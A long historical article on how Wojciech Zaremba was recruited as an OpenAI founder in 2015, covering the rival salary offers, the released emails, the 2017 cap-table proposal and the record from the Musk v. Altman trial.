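# Wojciech Zaremba and the founding of OpenAI: his recruitment, the rival offers and the court record

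## How Zaremba was recruited, up to November 2015

Wojciech Zaremba is a Polish computer scientist and one of the founders of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. OpenAI began as a non-profit research laboratory. Zaremba was still a doctoral student at New York University when it was announced on 11 December 2015. He later ran its robotics team, which trained a robot hand to solve a Rubik's Cube. He then ran a team that collects human feedback on the company's language models and uses it to train them.

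The evidence on how Zaremba came to join OpenAI is limited. He has told the story in interviews, the fullest of them more than five years later. The other founders rarely mention him in their own accounts. Emails from 2015 are also public, largely because Elon Musk, another founder, later sued OpenAI. They are good evidence of what the organisers intended and what they offered to pay, but much weaker evidence of who persuaded whom.

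### A student with a useful co-author

Zaremba studied mathematics and computer science at the University of Warsaw and was finishing a master's degree at the École Polytechnique in Paris when he began looking at doctoral programmes in 2012. He was interested in deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, which few people then worked on. He told Ward in *Alumni Q&A with Wojciech Zaremba, Co-Founder of OpenAI*, an interview for his old department, that only three universities in the world were pursuing it, those in Toronto, Montréal and New York. He started his doctorate at New York University in September 2013 under Rob Fergus, who remembers "a dazzling student". He then interned at Google and Facebook and, according to *Only 4 of OpenAI’s 11 Founders Are Still With the Company* (2024), at Nvidia.

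Zaremba recalled in Wisdom 2.0's *OpenAI Co-Founder, Wojciech Zaremba, Shares How OpenAI Was Built* (2025) that people in the field used to know each other, and that a conference which now draws thousands drew about 200. He knew Ilya Sutskever, a Google researcher who had trained in Toronto and helped build AlexNet, the image-recognition program that brought deep learning a wide following.

Zaremba and Sutskever had published together repeatedly by 2015. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), written with Fergus and others, showed that a change too slight for a person to notice could make a network misidentify what was in a picture. For *Learning to Execute* (2014), they trained a network to read short computer programs one character at a time and predict the output. *Recurrent Neural Network Regularization*, from the same year and with Oriol Vinyals as third author, gave a method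 for keeping networks that process sequences from memorising their training data. Zaremba had worked with Sutskever for about two years when he recommended him to OpenAI's organisers. That is the obvious reason for the recommendation, though Zaremba has not given it himself.

### Altman's plan

The proposal for the laboratory came from Sam Altman, who ran Y Combinator (YC), a Silicon Valley firm that invests in very young startups. On the evening of 25 May 2015 he wrote to Musk, the head of the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was almost certainly no, so it would be good if someone other than Google developed it first. He asked whether YC should start "a Manhattan Project for AI" and said he believed he could get many of the fifty or so best people. The technology would belong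 to the world through some kind of non-profit, but the staff would be paid as they would at a successful startup. Musk replied two hours later, "Probably worth a conversation." Their exchange is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a reader's compilation of the released correspondence, some of which OpenAI has also published.

By 24 June Altman had a more detailed plan. He wanted to start with 7 to 10 people in a spare YC building in Mountain View. The group would try to build general AI before anyone else and use it for "individual empowerment", with safety as "a first-class requirement". A board of five would decide how to use the technology when it was not obvious what would be good for the world. For the board, Altman proposed himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

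Altman also proposed paying the researchers a competitive salary plus shares in the startups that YC funds, so that their chance of getting rich would not depend on what they built. He expected this to remove some of the conflict between their interests and the mission. Musk agreed to the whole proposal in a one-line reply.

The plan lacked people who could do the research. Greg Brockman, who had just left as chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, went looking for them. Brockman has written that in August 2015 OpenAI was only an idea that came up over dinner with Musk, Altman, Sutskever and a handful of others. He told the court in 2026 that the dinner was in Menlo Park and that Musk arrived an hour late, according to The Verge's live updates from the trial (Lopatto and Lawler, 2026). In *Greg*, a blog post praising Brockman, Altman writes that he drove him home afterwards.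 By his account, Brockman asked questions for half the drive, said he was in, and spent the other half on logistics.

Sutskever also remembers the dinner, though not the name of the restaurant. University of Toronto's *This U of T alum is leading AI research* says the idea first emerged there. The emails predate the dinner by three months, but the idea may well have been new to most of the people at the table.

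Brockman and Altman then started to assemble a team. They were missing a core ingredient, which Brockman called "an AI technical visionary", and the search for one led him to Zaremba.

### New York and Napa

Zaremba gave his longest account of what happened next in *What could make AI conscious?*, an episode of Gradient Dissent, a podcast from Weights & Biases, which sells tools to machine-learning teams. *Only 4 of OpenAI's 11 Founders* dates the episode to 2021, which fits with Zaremba telling the host, Lukas Biewald, that he had recently disbanded the robotics team. Biewald, who said at the start that he had worked with Zaremba for a long time and was rooting for him, did not press him on any of this.

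Zaremba said he first heard the idea from Brockman in New York. They had agreed to meet at 5 p.m., but Zaremba usually did research all night and went to bed at six or seven in the morning, so he slept through the appointment and they met later. He also told Ward that he used to sleep from seven in the morning until five in the afternoon, so the meeting would have been around his usual waking time. Both descriptions of his hours are his own, but he had no obvious reason to invent them.

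The talk turned early to the company's mission, an awkward subject in 2015 because people in the field thought anyone who spoke about AI safety was "pretty much crazy". They said AI was so far off that one might as well worry about overpopulation on Mars. In his 2025 retelling for Wisdom 2.0, Zaremba instead recalled that AGI (artificial general intelligence, a machine with something like the full range of human abilities) was "a dirty word" among people who preferred to say they did machine learning. The two accounts are compatible, since someone who expects AGI in many decades, if ever, has little reason to worry now about making it safe. Zaremba by then thought AGI inevitable, which put him in the minority to whom Altman's plan, with general AI as its goal and safety among its first requirements, would have sounded sensible.

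By his own account, Zaremba also told Brockman that Sutskever was one of the most important people they had to have. "And we've got Ilya," he told Biewald.

Around November 2015, Zaremba attended a gathering in Napa, the wine country north of San Francisco. He lists Altman, Brockman and Sutskever among those present, along with John Schulman and Andrej Karpathy, two more researchers who became founders. They discussed what steps might lead to AGI and what was still missing. But the conversation that stayed with him took place in their spare time, when Altman went round the table asking everyone for their solution to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we have found no sign of aliens in so large a universe. People had sophisticated opinions on it. Zaremba remembers thinking "that's the group of people with whom I would like to work", because questions about AGI also seemed almost metaphysical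 to him.

By his account, Zaremba was attracted by the people and the size of the questions. He does not say on the podcast that concern about safety won him over, and what he does say is not enough to infer it. In 2025 he again stressed that people at the early meetings were "thinking big" and had no interest in solving one small problem. He also remembered that his mother was worried when he told her about the plan, because Google had free food.

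The Napa story stands up well. Farnam Street's *Greg Brockman*, the page for a recent podcast interview, credits the offsite with a three-step technical plan that OpenAI has followed for a decade. Brockman had described such a plan to Tech Brew's *On OpenAI’s 5th birthday, we chatted with co-founder Greg Brockman* (2020), where he recalled writing it down in November 2015:

1. Solve reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards.
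2. Solve unsupervised learning, in which it learns from data that no one has labelled.
3. Gradually learn more complicated things.

Zaremba remembers the group writing on a whiteboard the components they would have to solve. He named unsupervised learning and "sample-efficient" reinforcement learning (the kind that needs few trials), and admitted he had forgotten the rest. By 2025 the founders had been telling this story for years, so his memory is not wholly independent of Brockman's, but he was probably not reciting the official version, since he couldn't recall its third item.

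The date of the Napa offsite is a little firmer than his "I think November 2015" suggests. According to a machine-made summary of Brockman's podcast interview on Summify, he organised the offsite for researchers he had already identified, before any official offers existed. The summary is poor evidence by itself, but Brockman was emailing Musk about offer letters by 22 November, so if the summary is right, the group went to Napa before then. Brockman also told the court in 2026 that, before the launch, the group sat in traffic for an hour and a half and enjoyed themselves too much to notice. They may have been on their way to Napa, though Lopatto and Lawler do not give the destination.

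*Only 4 of OpenAI's 11 Founders Are Still With the Company* wrongly describes Zaremba as being introduced to Sutskever at Napa, along with Altman, Schulman and Karpathy. Zaremba had been writing papers with Sutskever since 2013, though he may have been meeting some of the others for the first time.

### Who recruited Sutskever

Zaremba's advice about Sutskever bears on who recruited Sutskever to OpenAI, a question several men have since argued over. When Musk's lawsuit came to trial in Oakland in spring 2026, he testified that he had come up with the idea and the name and "recruited the key people". He said he had persuaded Sutskever to leave Google while its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, kept trying to retain him, and that Page "refused to speak to me ever again", according to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*. Fortune (2023) had reported the quarrel before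 Musk sued, so he did not make it up for the jury. But it is limited evidence that Musk was responsible for recruiting Sutskever, because Page may have blamed him without knowing who else had been trying to recruit Sutskever.

Brockman told the same court that he had been closely involved in the effort to recruit Sutskever. Over several conversations, Sutskever would commit to leaving Google and then waver. With the announcement close, Brockman pressed him for a decision, and Sutskever agreed in a last-minute text message, Local News Matters reported.

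Altman gives a third version, which starts earlier. In it, Sutskever's name kept coming up as Altman searched for partners, so Altman "stalked" him at a conference, caught him in a hallway and pitched the idea. The two arranged to have dinner (Fortune, 2025).

These accounts can all be partly true, since one man may have made the first approach, another may have spent months persuading him, and a third may have supplied the money and a famous name. The emails help clarify the last stage. On 20 November Altman proposed a board consisting of Musk, Sutskever and himself, and two days later Brockman mentioned that he, Altman and Sutskever were considering new names for the laboratory. Sutskever was clearly closely involved by then. Yet on 11 December, the day of the announcement, Musk asked Altman whether Sutskever had come back with "a solid yes", and Altman replied that Sutskever had just given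 his word.

The messages closely match what Brockman described, and the men who wrote them were not trying to win a lawsuit. They also make it unlikely that Musk closed the deal himself, although he offered that same day to phone anyone who seemed uncertain. Texts shown at the trial also suggest that Sutskever confided in Brockman. In them, he said he feared that, with Musk around for half a day a week and paying for everything, the workplace "can become very stressful".

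Zaremba probably played a small part in Sutskever's recruitment. Sutskever and Brockman had both been at the August dinner. Brockman began gathering a team only after that dinner, so the New York meeting, dated only to 2015, most likely came later too. If so, Zaremba was recommending someone Brockman had already met. His advice that Sutskever was indispensable was still useful to Brockman, who by his own admission was not yet a machine-learning expert and had to judge people who were. Others were giving the same advice, if Sutskever's name came up as often as Altman remembers. Zaremba says that he told Brockman they had to have Sutskever and that they then got him, but he does not say that one led to the other.

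Zaremba is the only source for even this much. Brockman's testimony about Sutskever, as reported, does not include the advice, and neither does Altman's story of the conference hallway. Zaremba also left it out in 2025, when he said only that Altman and Brockman had been active in the recruiting, but that was a short onstage conversation and he left out much else. The advice is easy to believe, because one would expect it from him after two years of joint papers.

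### The first offers

By the second half of November, Brockman was sending out offer letters on behalf of what Altman was still calling "YC AI". He forwarded his template to Musk on 22 November. The salary was $175,000 a year. A separate letter promised 0.25% of each YC batch (a group of startups that YC takes on together) for which the recruit was present, nominally as payment for advising YC. Benefits included health insurance, paid parental leave, help with visas and unlimited holiday, with four weeks recommended. These were the organisers' first official offers, and Brockman asked recipients to forgive any bumpiness.

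The template does not include a recipient's name. A February 2016 email implies that Zaremba got these terms. In it, Brockman told Musk that the founding team had initially been offered $175,000 each, before a rise the day after the launch.

In the same February email, Brockman treated 0.12% of YC stock as equal to a bonus of $125,000 a year, after a steep discount because nobody could sell it for eight years. At that rate, the 0.25% of YC stock was worth about $260,000 a year, one and a half times the salary, and would be worth about $1.5 million by the time it could be sold. Brockman conceded that such shares were hard to value exactly, and a student considering a job could reasonably have valued them much lower.

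When Altman set out the structure on 20 November, Musk objected that the laboratory sounded like a subsidiary of YC and should be independent, and that paying people in YC stock on top of a non-profit's salary "muddies the alignment of incentives". He had agreed to this arrangement in June. Two days later, after seeing Brockman's template, he asked for a cash bonus as the default, which staff could choose to convert into shares in YC or perhaps SpaceX. The founding team kept the YC stock but could switch to the bonus. In February, Brockman did not know whether anyone had switched.

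Altman also wrote on 20 November that the bylaws would forbid releasing, without the board's consent, any technology that might compromise "the safety of humanity", and that the researchers' employment contracts would refer to this rule. If the lawyers included that reference, Zaremba's contract committed him in writing to a concern about safety that, as he remembers it, could get a researcher taken for a crank.

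## The rival offers of December 2015 and what Zaremba said about them

OpenAI's organisers knew that rivals would pay more, and for a while they planned to say so publicly. On 8 December 2015, three days before the launch, Musk sent Altman a draft opening for the announcement that included the line "the pay is low compared to what others will offer". Altman rewrote the passage but kept that line. Both drafts are in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. In both, they hoped that the goal and the structure would matter more than pay to the best people in the field.

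### The day of the launch

At 11:30 a.m. on 11 December, Altman wrote to Musk that he had "just got word" that DeepMind, the London AI laboratory owned by Google, planned to give everyone in OpenAI "massive counteroffers" the next day "to try to kill it". He said DeepMind was already "literally cornering people" at NIPS, the big annual machine-learning conference, held that week.

Altman asked whether Musk objected to raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. He thought they were all motivated by the mission, but that a raise would be a good signal that OpenAI would take care of them. Musk replied with a question about Sutskever, and the compilation contains no reply from Musk about the money.

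Altman reported at 12:15 that Sutskever was committed. Twenty minutes later he wrote that everyone felt great and was saying things like "bring on the deepmind offers". The announcement naming Sutskever went out at 1:30 p.m. Pacific time, little more than an hour after Altman reported his commitment.

That afternoon Musk congratulated the team by email. He wrote that they were "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin" and that recruiting mattered more than anything else. He advised them to look closely at brilliant people who had not finished their degrees, and to hire them before they made a breakthrough. Zaremba fitted that description, but he is the only member of the founding team missing from the list of recipients. He may still have been undecided, but it is at least as likely that someone left his address out by mistake, since OpenAI had just named him as a founder.

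Altman's warning is good evidence of what he feared that morning, but weak evidence of what DeepMind did, because he was passing on something he had heard. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*, a news report on the released correspondence, quotes the warning as a sign that DeepMind "seemingly didn't welcome the competition". The word "seemingly" is warranted, since no released email from the following days describes a DeepMind offer arriving.

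### What Zaremba told Wired

Zaremba described the offer he received to the journalist Cade Metz for *Inside OpenAI, Elon Musk's Wild Plan to Set Artificial Intelligence Free*, which Wired published in April 2016. Metz wrote that powerful technology companies had learned of the project and made its new recruits last-minute offers large enough to force Musk and Altman to delay the announcement. Zaremba called the amount he was offered "borderline crazy" and put it at two or three times his market value.

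The offers put Zaremba off and pushed him further towards OpenAI, which he decided was the best place to be. He told Metz that he had enormous respect for companies like Google and Facebook, but felt that the money was meant at least as much to prevent OpenAI from being founded as to hire him.

Zaremba took the size of the offer as information about the people making it, which is a more specific reason than preferring a good cause to a large salary. If a company will pay three times what a researcher is worth, it is presumably buying something besides the research. Altman had drawn the same conclusion about DeepMind on launch day. Zaremba may have got the idea from the organisers, since the group was evidently discussing the offers, or he may have worked it out himself.

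By then Zaremba was an OpenAI employee talking to a reporter about OpenAI. The laboratory was still recruiting, and a story about its researchers turning down large offers from rich companies was excellent publicity. Wired checked at least some of what it printed. On 21 March, Brockman told Musk that a fact-checker had sent him questions for a Wired article, almost certainly this one. He forwarded the two he wanted to agree on with Musk, about giving research away and keeping AI out of malicious hands. It is not known whether anyone checked the offers.

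Later writers shortened the story and changed it. In the New York University profile, Ward wrote that Zaremba turned down job offers from the tech giants, with "borderline crazy" salaries, to join OpenAI and advance "its mission of AI for all". According to Wired, he was already heading to OpenAI when the offers came, and they made him keener to join. Ward left out that reaction and gave the mission as Zaremba's reason. Because the profile's previous sentence is about his internships at Google and Facebook, readers may also assume that both companies had made him offers, which Zaremba did not tell Metz.

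Brown, in *Elon Musk-Linked OpenAI is Paying Researchers Huge Money to Save Humanity*, got the quotation backwards, citing the Wired interview but reporting that Zaremba had found OpenAI's offer "borderline crazy". Anyone who read the phrase only there would conclude that he had joined for the money.

### Brockman's figures

Zaremba did not give Metz a dollar figure. The only one on record is in the email about pay that Brockman sent to Musk on 21 February 2016. OpenAI was making its first full-time offers since the launch, and Brockman wanted guidance on what to pay. In a short list of what other companies were paying, he wrote that Zaremba "was verbally offered ~$1.25M/year at FAIR (no concrete letter though)". FAIR stood for Facebook AI Research.

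These are the main figures in the email, all of them Brockman's:

| Who | Employer | Yearly pay |
|---|---|---|
| Wojciech Zaremba | FAIR | About $1.25 million, offered verbally |
| Andrew Tulloch | Facebook | $800,000, much of it in stock he did not yet fully own |
| Ian Goodfellow | Google | $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock |
| Unnamed recruits | Apple | $550,000 in cash, presumably with stock on top |
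| John Schulman | DeepMind | $250,000 in all, which he thought he could easily push to $300,000 |
| Founding team | OpenAI | $275,000 and 0.25% of YC stock |
| New recruits | OpenAI | $175,000 and a target bonus of $125,000 |

Tulloch and Goodfellow were the two people Brockman was then trying to hire, so their figures are for jobs they already held. The figures for Zaremba and Schulman are for offers they had not taken. Brockman listed himself, Sutskever and another founder, Trevor Blackwell, as special cases and did not give their pay.

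On 12 December, the day Altman expected DeepMind to make counteroffers, OpenAI raised each founding team member's salary from $175,000 to $275,000. The $100,000 rise was the bottom of the range he had proposed. According to Brockman, the organisers told the team that they were financially committed to its members and wanted "a personal promise to ignore all counteroffers" in return. For the nine-person team, the rise cost at most $900,000 a year, less than Facebook had reportedly offered Zaremba alone.

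Facebook's $1.25 million offer was about seven times the salary OpenAI first offered and four and a half times the raised one. Those ratios exclude the YC stock, worth about $260,000 on Brockman's valuation. He discounted the eventual sum by 20% for each of the eight years before anyone could sell, which leaves about 17% of it. Adding the stock to the raised salary brings the package to roughly $535,000, and Facebook's offer was about 2.3 times that.

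It is unclear what period the $260,000 covers. Brockman was pricing an annual bonus, so it most naturally means a year. However, the offer letters promised 0.25% of each YC batch, and YC took on two batches a year. If the 0.12% that he equated with the bonus meant a share of a single batch, a researcher who stayed all year would receive about $520,000 in stock, and the whole package would be worth nearly $800,000. Facebook's offer would then be only about 1.6 times as large. It is not known how much of this arithmetic Zaremba did in December 2015.

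If Zaremba had the Facebook offer in mind when he spoke to Metz, then $1.25 million was two or three times his market value, which would put that value between about $420,000 and $625,000 a year. That range is believable, because Metz (2018), in *AI researchers earning over $1m at non-profit organisations*, reported that AI specialists with little or no industry experience could make $300,000 to $500,000 in salary and stock. However, those figures are from two years later, when pay had been climbing.

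Schulman's case fits less well. If the going rate for a promising young researcher in 2015 was $250,000 to $300,000, two or three times that is $500,000 to $900,000, well short of what Brockman reported. Zaremba may have thought he was worth more than that rate, had a different offer in mind, or been speaking loosely.

By the first calculation, OpenAI's $535,000 package was in the middle of the range for Zaremba's market value. If that is right, he turned down a windfall but didn't take much of a pay cut, as long as he believed in the YC stock, though he was clearly underpaid in cash alone.

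### Where the accounts do not fit

Altman was afraid of DeepMind, but the one recorded offer to Zaremba came from Facebook. Both accounts can be true, since Metz wrote of several companies, Zaremba had been an intern at Facebook, and Altman could only warn Musk about what he had heard. But Altman's email can't be used to confirm Zaremba's story, because the two men may have been talking about offers from different companies.

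DeepMind's part in the bidding is also the least well documented. Its offer to Schulman was lower than the salary OpenAI was paying after the rise, so it was hardly massive, but Brockman did not date it and it may have been an ordinary job offer from earlier in the year. Google itself certainly bid high for Sutskever. In February, Brockman worried about what would happen if Google started "throwing around the numbers they threw at Ilya" to keep Goodfellow. The only hint that Zaremba had an alternative at Google is the story he told Wisdom 2.0 about his mother's regret over the free food, and she may just have been thinking of his internship.

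The Facebook offer has no date either. Zaremba told Metz that his came at the last minute, and Brockman wrote only that Facebook had made one before 21 February. If it came in the autumn, before Zaremba had agreed to anything, it was just a generous job offer, and his suspicion that the money was meant to stop OpenAI would hardly apply to it.

Nothing in the released emails supports Metz's statement that the offers delayed the announcement. Musk and Altman were still redrafting the opening on 8 December, and on the 11th Altman gave the release time as settled and did not mention an earlier date. But only a few emails survive from that week, and the organisers also talked by phone. A short delay while Sutskever made up his mind would be consistent with everything else known about those days, and would make him, rather than Zaremba, the likely cause.

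The $1.25 million figure is second-hand. Brockman presumably heard it from Zaremba, who heard it from someone at Facebook, and as far as the record shows, nobody wrote it down at the time. Brockman also had a reason to cite it, because he was asking Musk whether OpenAI should keep paying everyone roughly the same, and high figures from rivals were an argument for making exceptions. Musk took them that way and replied, "Let's go higher."

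But Brockman could also use the figure to argue against higher pay. When Tulloch was close to accepting but unhappy about the pay cut, Brockman suggested holding firm and telling him to join only if he was excited enough, since "others have left more behind". Zaremba's is the only sum in the list larger than Tulloch's $800,000, so he was probably one of those others. Brockman also included figures that didn't support higher pay, such as Schulman's, and he volunteered that Zaremba had no letter. He was most likely repeating in good faith what he had heard. Even so, a number a recruiter mentions in conversation may be an opening bid or a boast, and Facebook never had to honour this one.

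### Money and motive

Zaremba's refusal shows that money alone was not enough to win him over. He passed up about $700,000 a year on Brockman's valuation of the stock, or about $450,000 if the stock was worth twice as much. He could not have been counting on OpenAI shares that later became worth a fortune, because OpenAI was a non-profit in 2015 and had no shares to give.

The pay rise also can't explain why he joined. OpenAI named him as a founder on 11 December and raised his salary on the 12th, so he had apparently already accepted $175,000 and the YC stock. The rise may have helped to keep him there. In his email that morning, Altman said he believed the researchers were there for the mission, but he wanted to pay them up to $200,000 more in case he was wrong. The organisers' request for a promise to ignore counteroffers suggests the same doubt. No record shows whether Zaremba gave that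 promise, or whether he had already turned Facebook down when they asked.

Researchers who turned down higher offers to join OpenAI could still be very well paid. Sutskever told Metz in 2018 that he had turned down several times the pay he accepted at OpenAI, and added, "Others did the same." This supports Zaremba's story in a general way, but Sutskever was also a founder and had the same interest in telling it. Tax filings showed that OpenAI paid Sutskever more than $1.9 million in 2016. It paid Goodfellow more than $800,000, including a signing bonus, for a year in which he started in March, slightly more than the $765,000 a year he had been getting at Google. The flat pay scale that Brockman was asking about in February therefore did not last. Metz did not report what Zaremba earned.

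Zaremba's reasons for turning down the money are harder to establish, because he has stressed different things at different times. He told Wired that he had reacted against the companies bidding for him. Five years later, when Biewald asked him on Gradient Dissent about starting OpenAI, he talked about the people at Napa and their questions, and did not mention the offers. Both accounts can be true. The Napa gathering came before the launch-week bidding, so he may already have wanted to work with the group when the offers annoyed him. The Wired account is better evidence of how he felt about the money, since he gave it within months of the offers.

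Ward attributes Zaremba's choice to the mission, but Zaremba's own words support this only indirectly. He told Biewald that most scientists, himself included, are driven by the pleasure of solving hard puzzles. But he had also realised "at some point of my life" that he already had everything he needed, and he wanted to make sure there was enough for others. If he felt that way in December 2015, he would have found $1.25 million easy to refuse. He did not say when he came to this realisation, though, and it would have been easier to reach after several years on an OpenAI salary than as a student.

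## What the court documents show of his role

No message that Zaremba wrote in OpenAI's early years appears to have become public, so nobody can compare what he later said about joining with what he said at the time. The documents released in Musk's lawsuit are mostly by Musk, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, and they seldom mention Zaremba. The most informative document about his standing is a September 2017 proposal for dividing shares, from nearly two years after he joined.

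### How the papers became public

OpenAI (2024) published the first emails on 5 March, a few days after Musk first sued. More came out in court filings that November, and OpenAI responded on 13 December by publishing a second selection. During the trial, exhibits became public in batches from 29 April 2026. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) describes those released up to 1 May.

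Musk, who gave OpenAI about $38 million in its first years, accused Altman and Brockman of betraying its charitable purpose and enriching themselves by building a business on it, with Microsoft's help. OpenAI's lawyers replied that nobody had promised it would stay a non-profit forever, that Musk had sued too late, and that he wanted to hold back a competitor to his own company, xAI.

A jury of nine sided with OpenAI on 18 May 2026 after deliberating for less than two hours. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The Decoder (2026) reported that the jurors answered only the questions about the time limit for suing. The verdict therefore does not settle whose account of OpenAI's early years is right. Musk called the result "a calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth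 Circuit, a federal appeals court, according to Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

Zaremba does not seem to have testified. KTVU named about a dozen witnesses in its updates from the trial's last week, and he is not among them. No deposition (sworn pretrial testimony) from him has surfaced, though one may exist, since lawyers often take more depositions than they use. OpenAI did call another of its researchers, Josh Achiam, to describe how Musk had called him a "jackass" at a staff meeting in February 2018.

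Zaremba's absence from most of the papers is weak evidence that his role was small, because both sides chose what to publish with the lawsuit in mind. In *The truth Elon left out* (2026), OpenAI accused Musk of cherry-picking from Brockman's private journal, then published longer extracts that it had selected. The lawyers wanted to know what Musk had been promised, what he had demanded and when he had learned of OpenAI's plans. How Brockman recruited Zaremba, then a student in New York, had little bearing on those questions.

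### The names of December 2015

The announcement of 11 December 2015, which became Exhibit 17, names Zaremba in the founding team. Sutskever appears as research director and Brockman as chief technology officer, followed by seven other researchers and engineers in alphabetical order, with Zaremba last. Altman and Musk were the co-chairs. OpenAI counted Zaremba as a founder from the day it was announced, but because the list is alphabetical, his place in it doesn't show how much he mattered compared with the other six.

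Zaremba was not on the board that Altman proposed on 20 November, which consisted of Altman, Musk and Sutskever, who would then elect two outsiders by majority vote. Zaremba was about to become an employee, so he was not a natural candidate for either outside seat. A month earlier, Altman had also suggested a "Safety Board" that would have to approve the release of anything dangerous. It would start with Altman and Musk and might gain three more members over the following year, but The Verge mentions no candidates. Anyone who describes Zaremba as one of OpenAI's original directors is probably confusing the founders with the board.

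That November, after a call with Brockman, Musk wrote to Altman that he was "super impressed with everyone so far". The remark, as The Verge quotes it, is about the team as a whole. Musk may have had Zaremba in mind, who had been at Napa and was an obvious person for Brockman to mention.

Zaremba's absence from the eight listed recipients of Musk's welcome email on launch day is weak evidence that he was still undecided. The list comes from *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, and published versions of these emails sometimes list different recipients. For example, this compilation shows Musk's chief of staff and another of his advisers copied on an important email of 20 September 2017, but the version OpenAI published lists neither.

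From May 2015 to the spring of 2018, the compilation contains no email to or from Zaremba. It mentions him by name only once, in Brockman's email about pay.

### The cap table

By the summer of 2017, OpenAI's leaders had concluded that they would need billions of dollars for computing power, far more than they expected to raise as a non-profit. They began negotiating with Musk over a for-profit company. Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk and OpenAI, talked to Brockman and Sutskever at the end of August and wrote down their concerns. Brockman still leaned towards an equal split of the shares, and both men thought the employee share pool was too small. In messages between Zilis and Brockman a week later, one of them wrote that Musk sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about owning between 50% and 60%.

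The proposed cap table, which lists the share of the company each person would own, dates from that September. It appears in Exhibit 153, an email to Musk from Jared Birchall, who managed Musk's money. Birchall attached what he called a "more user friendly version" of the table that Sutskever and Brockman were proposing, so he may have changed the layout, but the numbers were presumably theirs.

Musk would have owned 51.20% of the company, and Altman, Sutskever and Brockman 11.01% each, leaving 15.77% for everyone else. The Verge adds that the table listed the initial employees by name or nickname, with proposed equity for each, but does not print the amounts. "Woj" and "John", presumably Zaremba and Schulman, were reportedly to receive 2% each, and other researchers between 0.1% and 0.6% each.

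If those figures are right, Zaremba and Schulman would each have had less than a fifth of what the three leaders were getting, but more than three times as much as the next researcher. OpenAI had 55 people that July, by Sutskever's count. The figures are much better evidence of Zaremba's standing than the alphabetical list of 2015, because Sutskever and Brockman had worked with him every day and had to decide how much each person should get.

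It is harder to say how much of the 2% was for helping to found OpenAI. Being a founder was probably not enough by itself to get that much. Diederik Kingma, another member of the founding team, was still at OpenAI in January 2018, so he was presumably among the researchers with 0.6% or less. Zaremba and Schulman most likely had more because of the work they had done since the founding.

In Zaremba's case, that work was probably robotics, which he led in OpenAI's early years. The robot hand was one of the projects OpenAI was proudest of in the months before the table. On 20 July, Sutskever told Musk that the hand could solve a Rubik's Cube in simulation and that a physical robot would do the same in September. That was far too optimistic, since Altman was still promising a demonstration in December 2018. In November 2017, Brockman was counting on the hand and a program that played the video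 game Dota 2 to transform OpenAI's chances of raising money. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told the court in 2026 that he had seen a cube-solving robot on a visit to OpenAI's offices.

Zaremba's name does not appear in any of the released emails about the robot hand. Sutskever was telling Musk, a donor, what OpenAI had achieved and did not need to say who had done it. The emails therefore understate the contribution of anyone who ran a project but did not deal with Musk.

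The 2% may also reflect the cost of keeping Zaremba. Musk had hired Karpathy away to Tesla in June 2017, and Brockman wrote the following January that OpenAI was losing people almost entirely over pay. Facebook had reportedly offered Zaremba $1.25 million a year while he was still a student. Two years later he would have been more expensive, and companies commonly use large blocks of shares to keep people from leaving.

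The three leaders may have planned to pay for part of their 11%, so the gap between 11% and 2% may reflect investment as well as past contributions. In another email that September, Brockman told Musk that he and Altman could invest much more than Sutskever, who could put in more than $2.5 million if he borrowed from one or both of them. The Verge's description of that email mentions no investment by Zaremba.

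The table was also only a bargaining proposal. Sutskever and Brockman wanted a larger pool for employees, and generous figures for named people may have been part of their case. Musk answered the email about investments with "Guys, you are pushing too hard here." On 20 September, Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk and Altman that the planned structure could leave Musk with "unilateral absolute control" of AGI. Nine minutes later, Musk replied that discussions were over. The planned company never went ahead, so Zaremba never received the 2%.

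The 2017 plan did not give Zaremba a board seat either. Musk would have appointed four directors, and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would have had one seat each, as Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* also reports. Musk wanted holders of common stock to elect those three directors. Zaremba would have had a vote with common stock, but Musk expected Altman, Brockman and Sutskever to hold the seats in practice.

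Zaremba probably knew about the negotiations. After they collapsed, Altman complained to Zilis that Brockman and Sutskever had kept the whole team informed throughout, which he thought was distracting. The emails show no sign that anyone asked Zaremba what he thought.

### The Teslas

In July 2017, shortly before the talks became serious, Musk offered Tesla Model 3 cars to some of OpenAI's founding members to thank them for their work. An OpenAI official later acknowledged a gift of four Tesla sedans, together worth about $250,000.

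Two of the cars went to Brockman and Sutskever, according to WIRED's *I Actually Thought He Was Going to Hit Me*. *How Elon Musk left OpenAI, according to Greg Brockman* reports that Musk gave one to "each of his co-founders", and that Brockman suspected Musk was buttering them up. Musk had ten co-founders, so they can't each have received a car if there were only four.

Zaremba may well have received one of the other two cars. If Musk was rewarding the most important staff, Zaremba and Schulman were the obvious choices after Brockman and Sutskever, at least on the reported cap table. But Altman was also a co-founder, and if he got a car, only one was left. This is a guess, because no released document is known to name the other two recipients.

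### Zaremba's side in the dispute

Zaremba took a public position on the lawsuit in OpenAI's March 2024 reply to Musk, which lists him as an author with Altman, Brockman, Schulman and Sutskever. They wrote that Musk had wanted majority ownership, initial control of the board and to be chief executive, and that they had refused because it was against OpenAI's mission for any one person to have absolute control.

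The five signatories were apparently all the founders still at the company, so Zaremba's signature does not show that he took part in the 2017 negotiations. The emails suggest he did not. When Sutskever and Brockman asked for a meeting to rescue the talks, they wanted "all four of us", meaning themselves, Altman and Musk. When he signed, Zaremba may have been relying on what his colleagues had told him at the time of the talks, or on the emails the company was about to publish.

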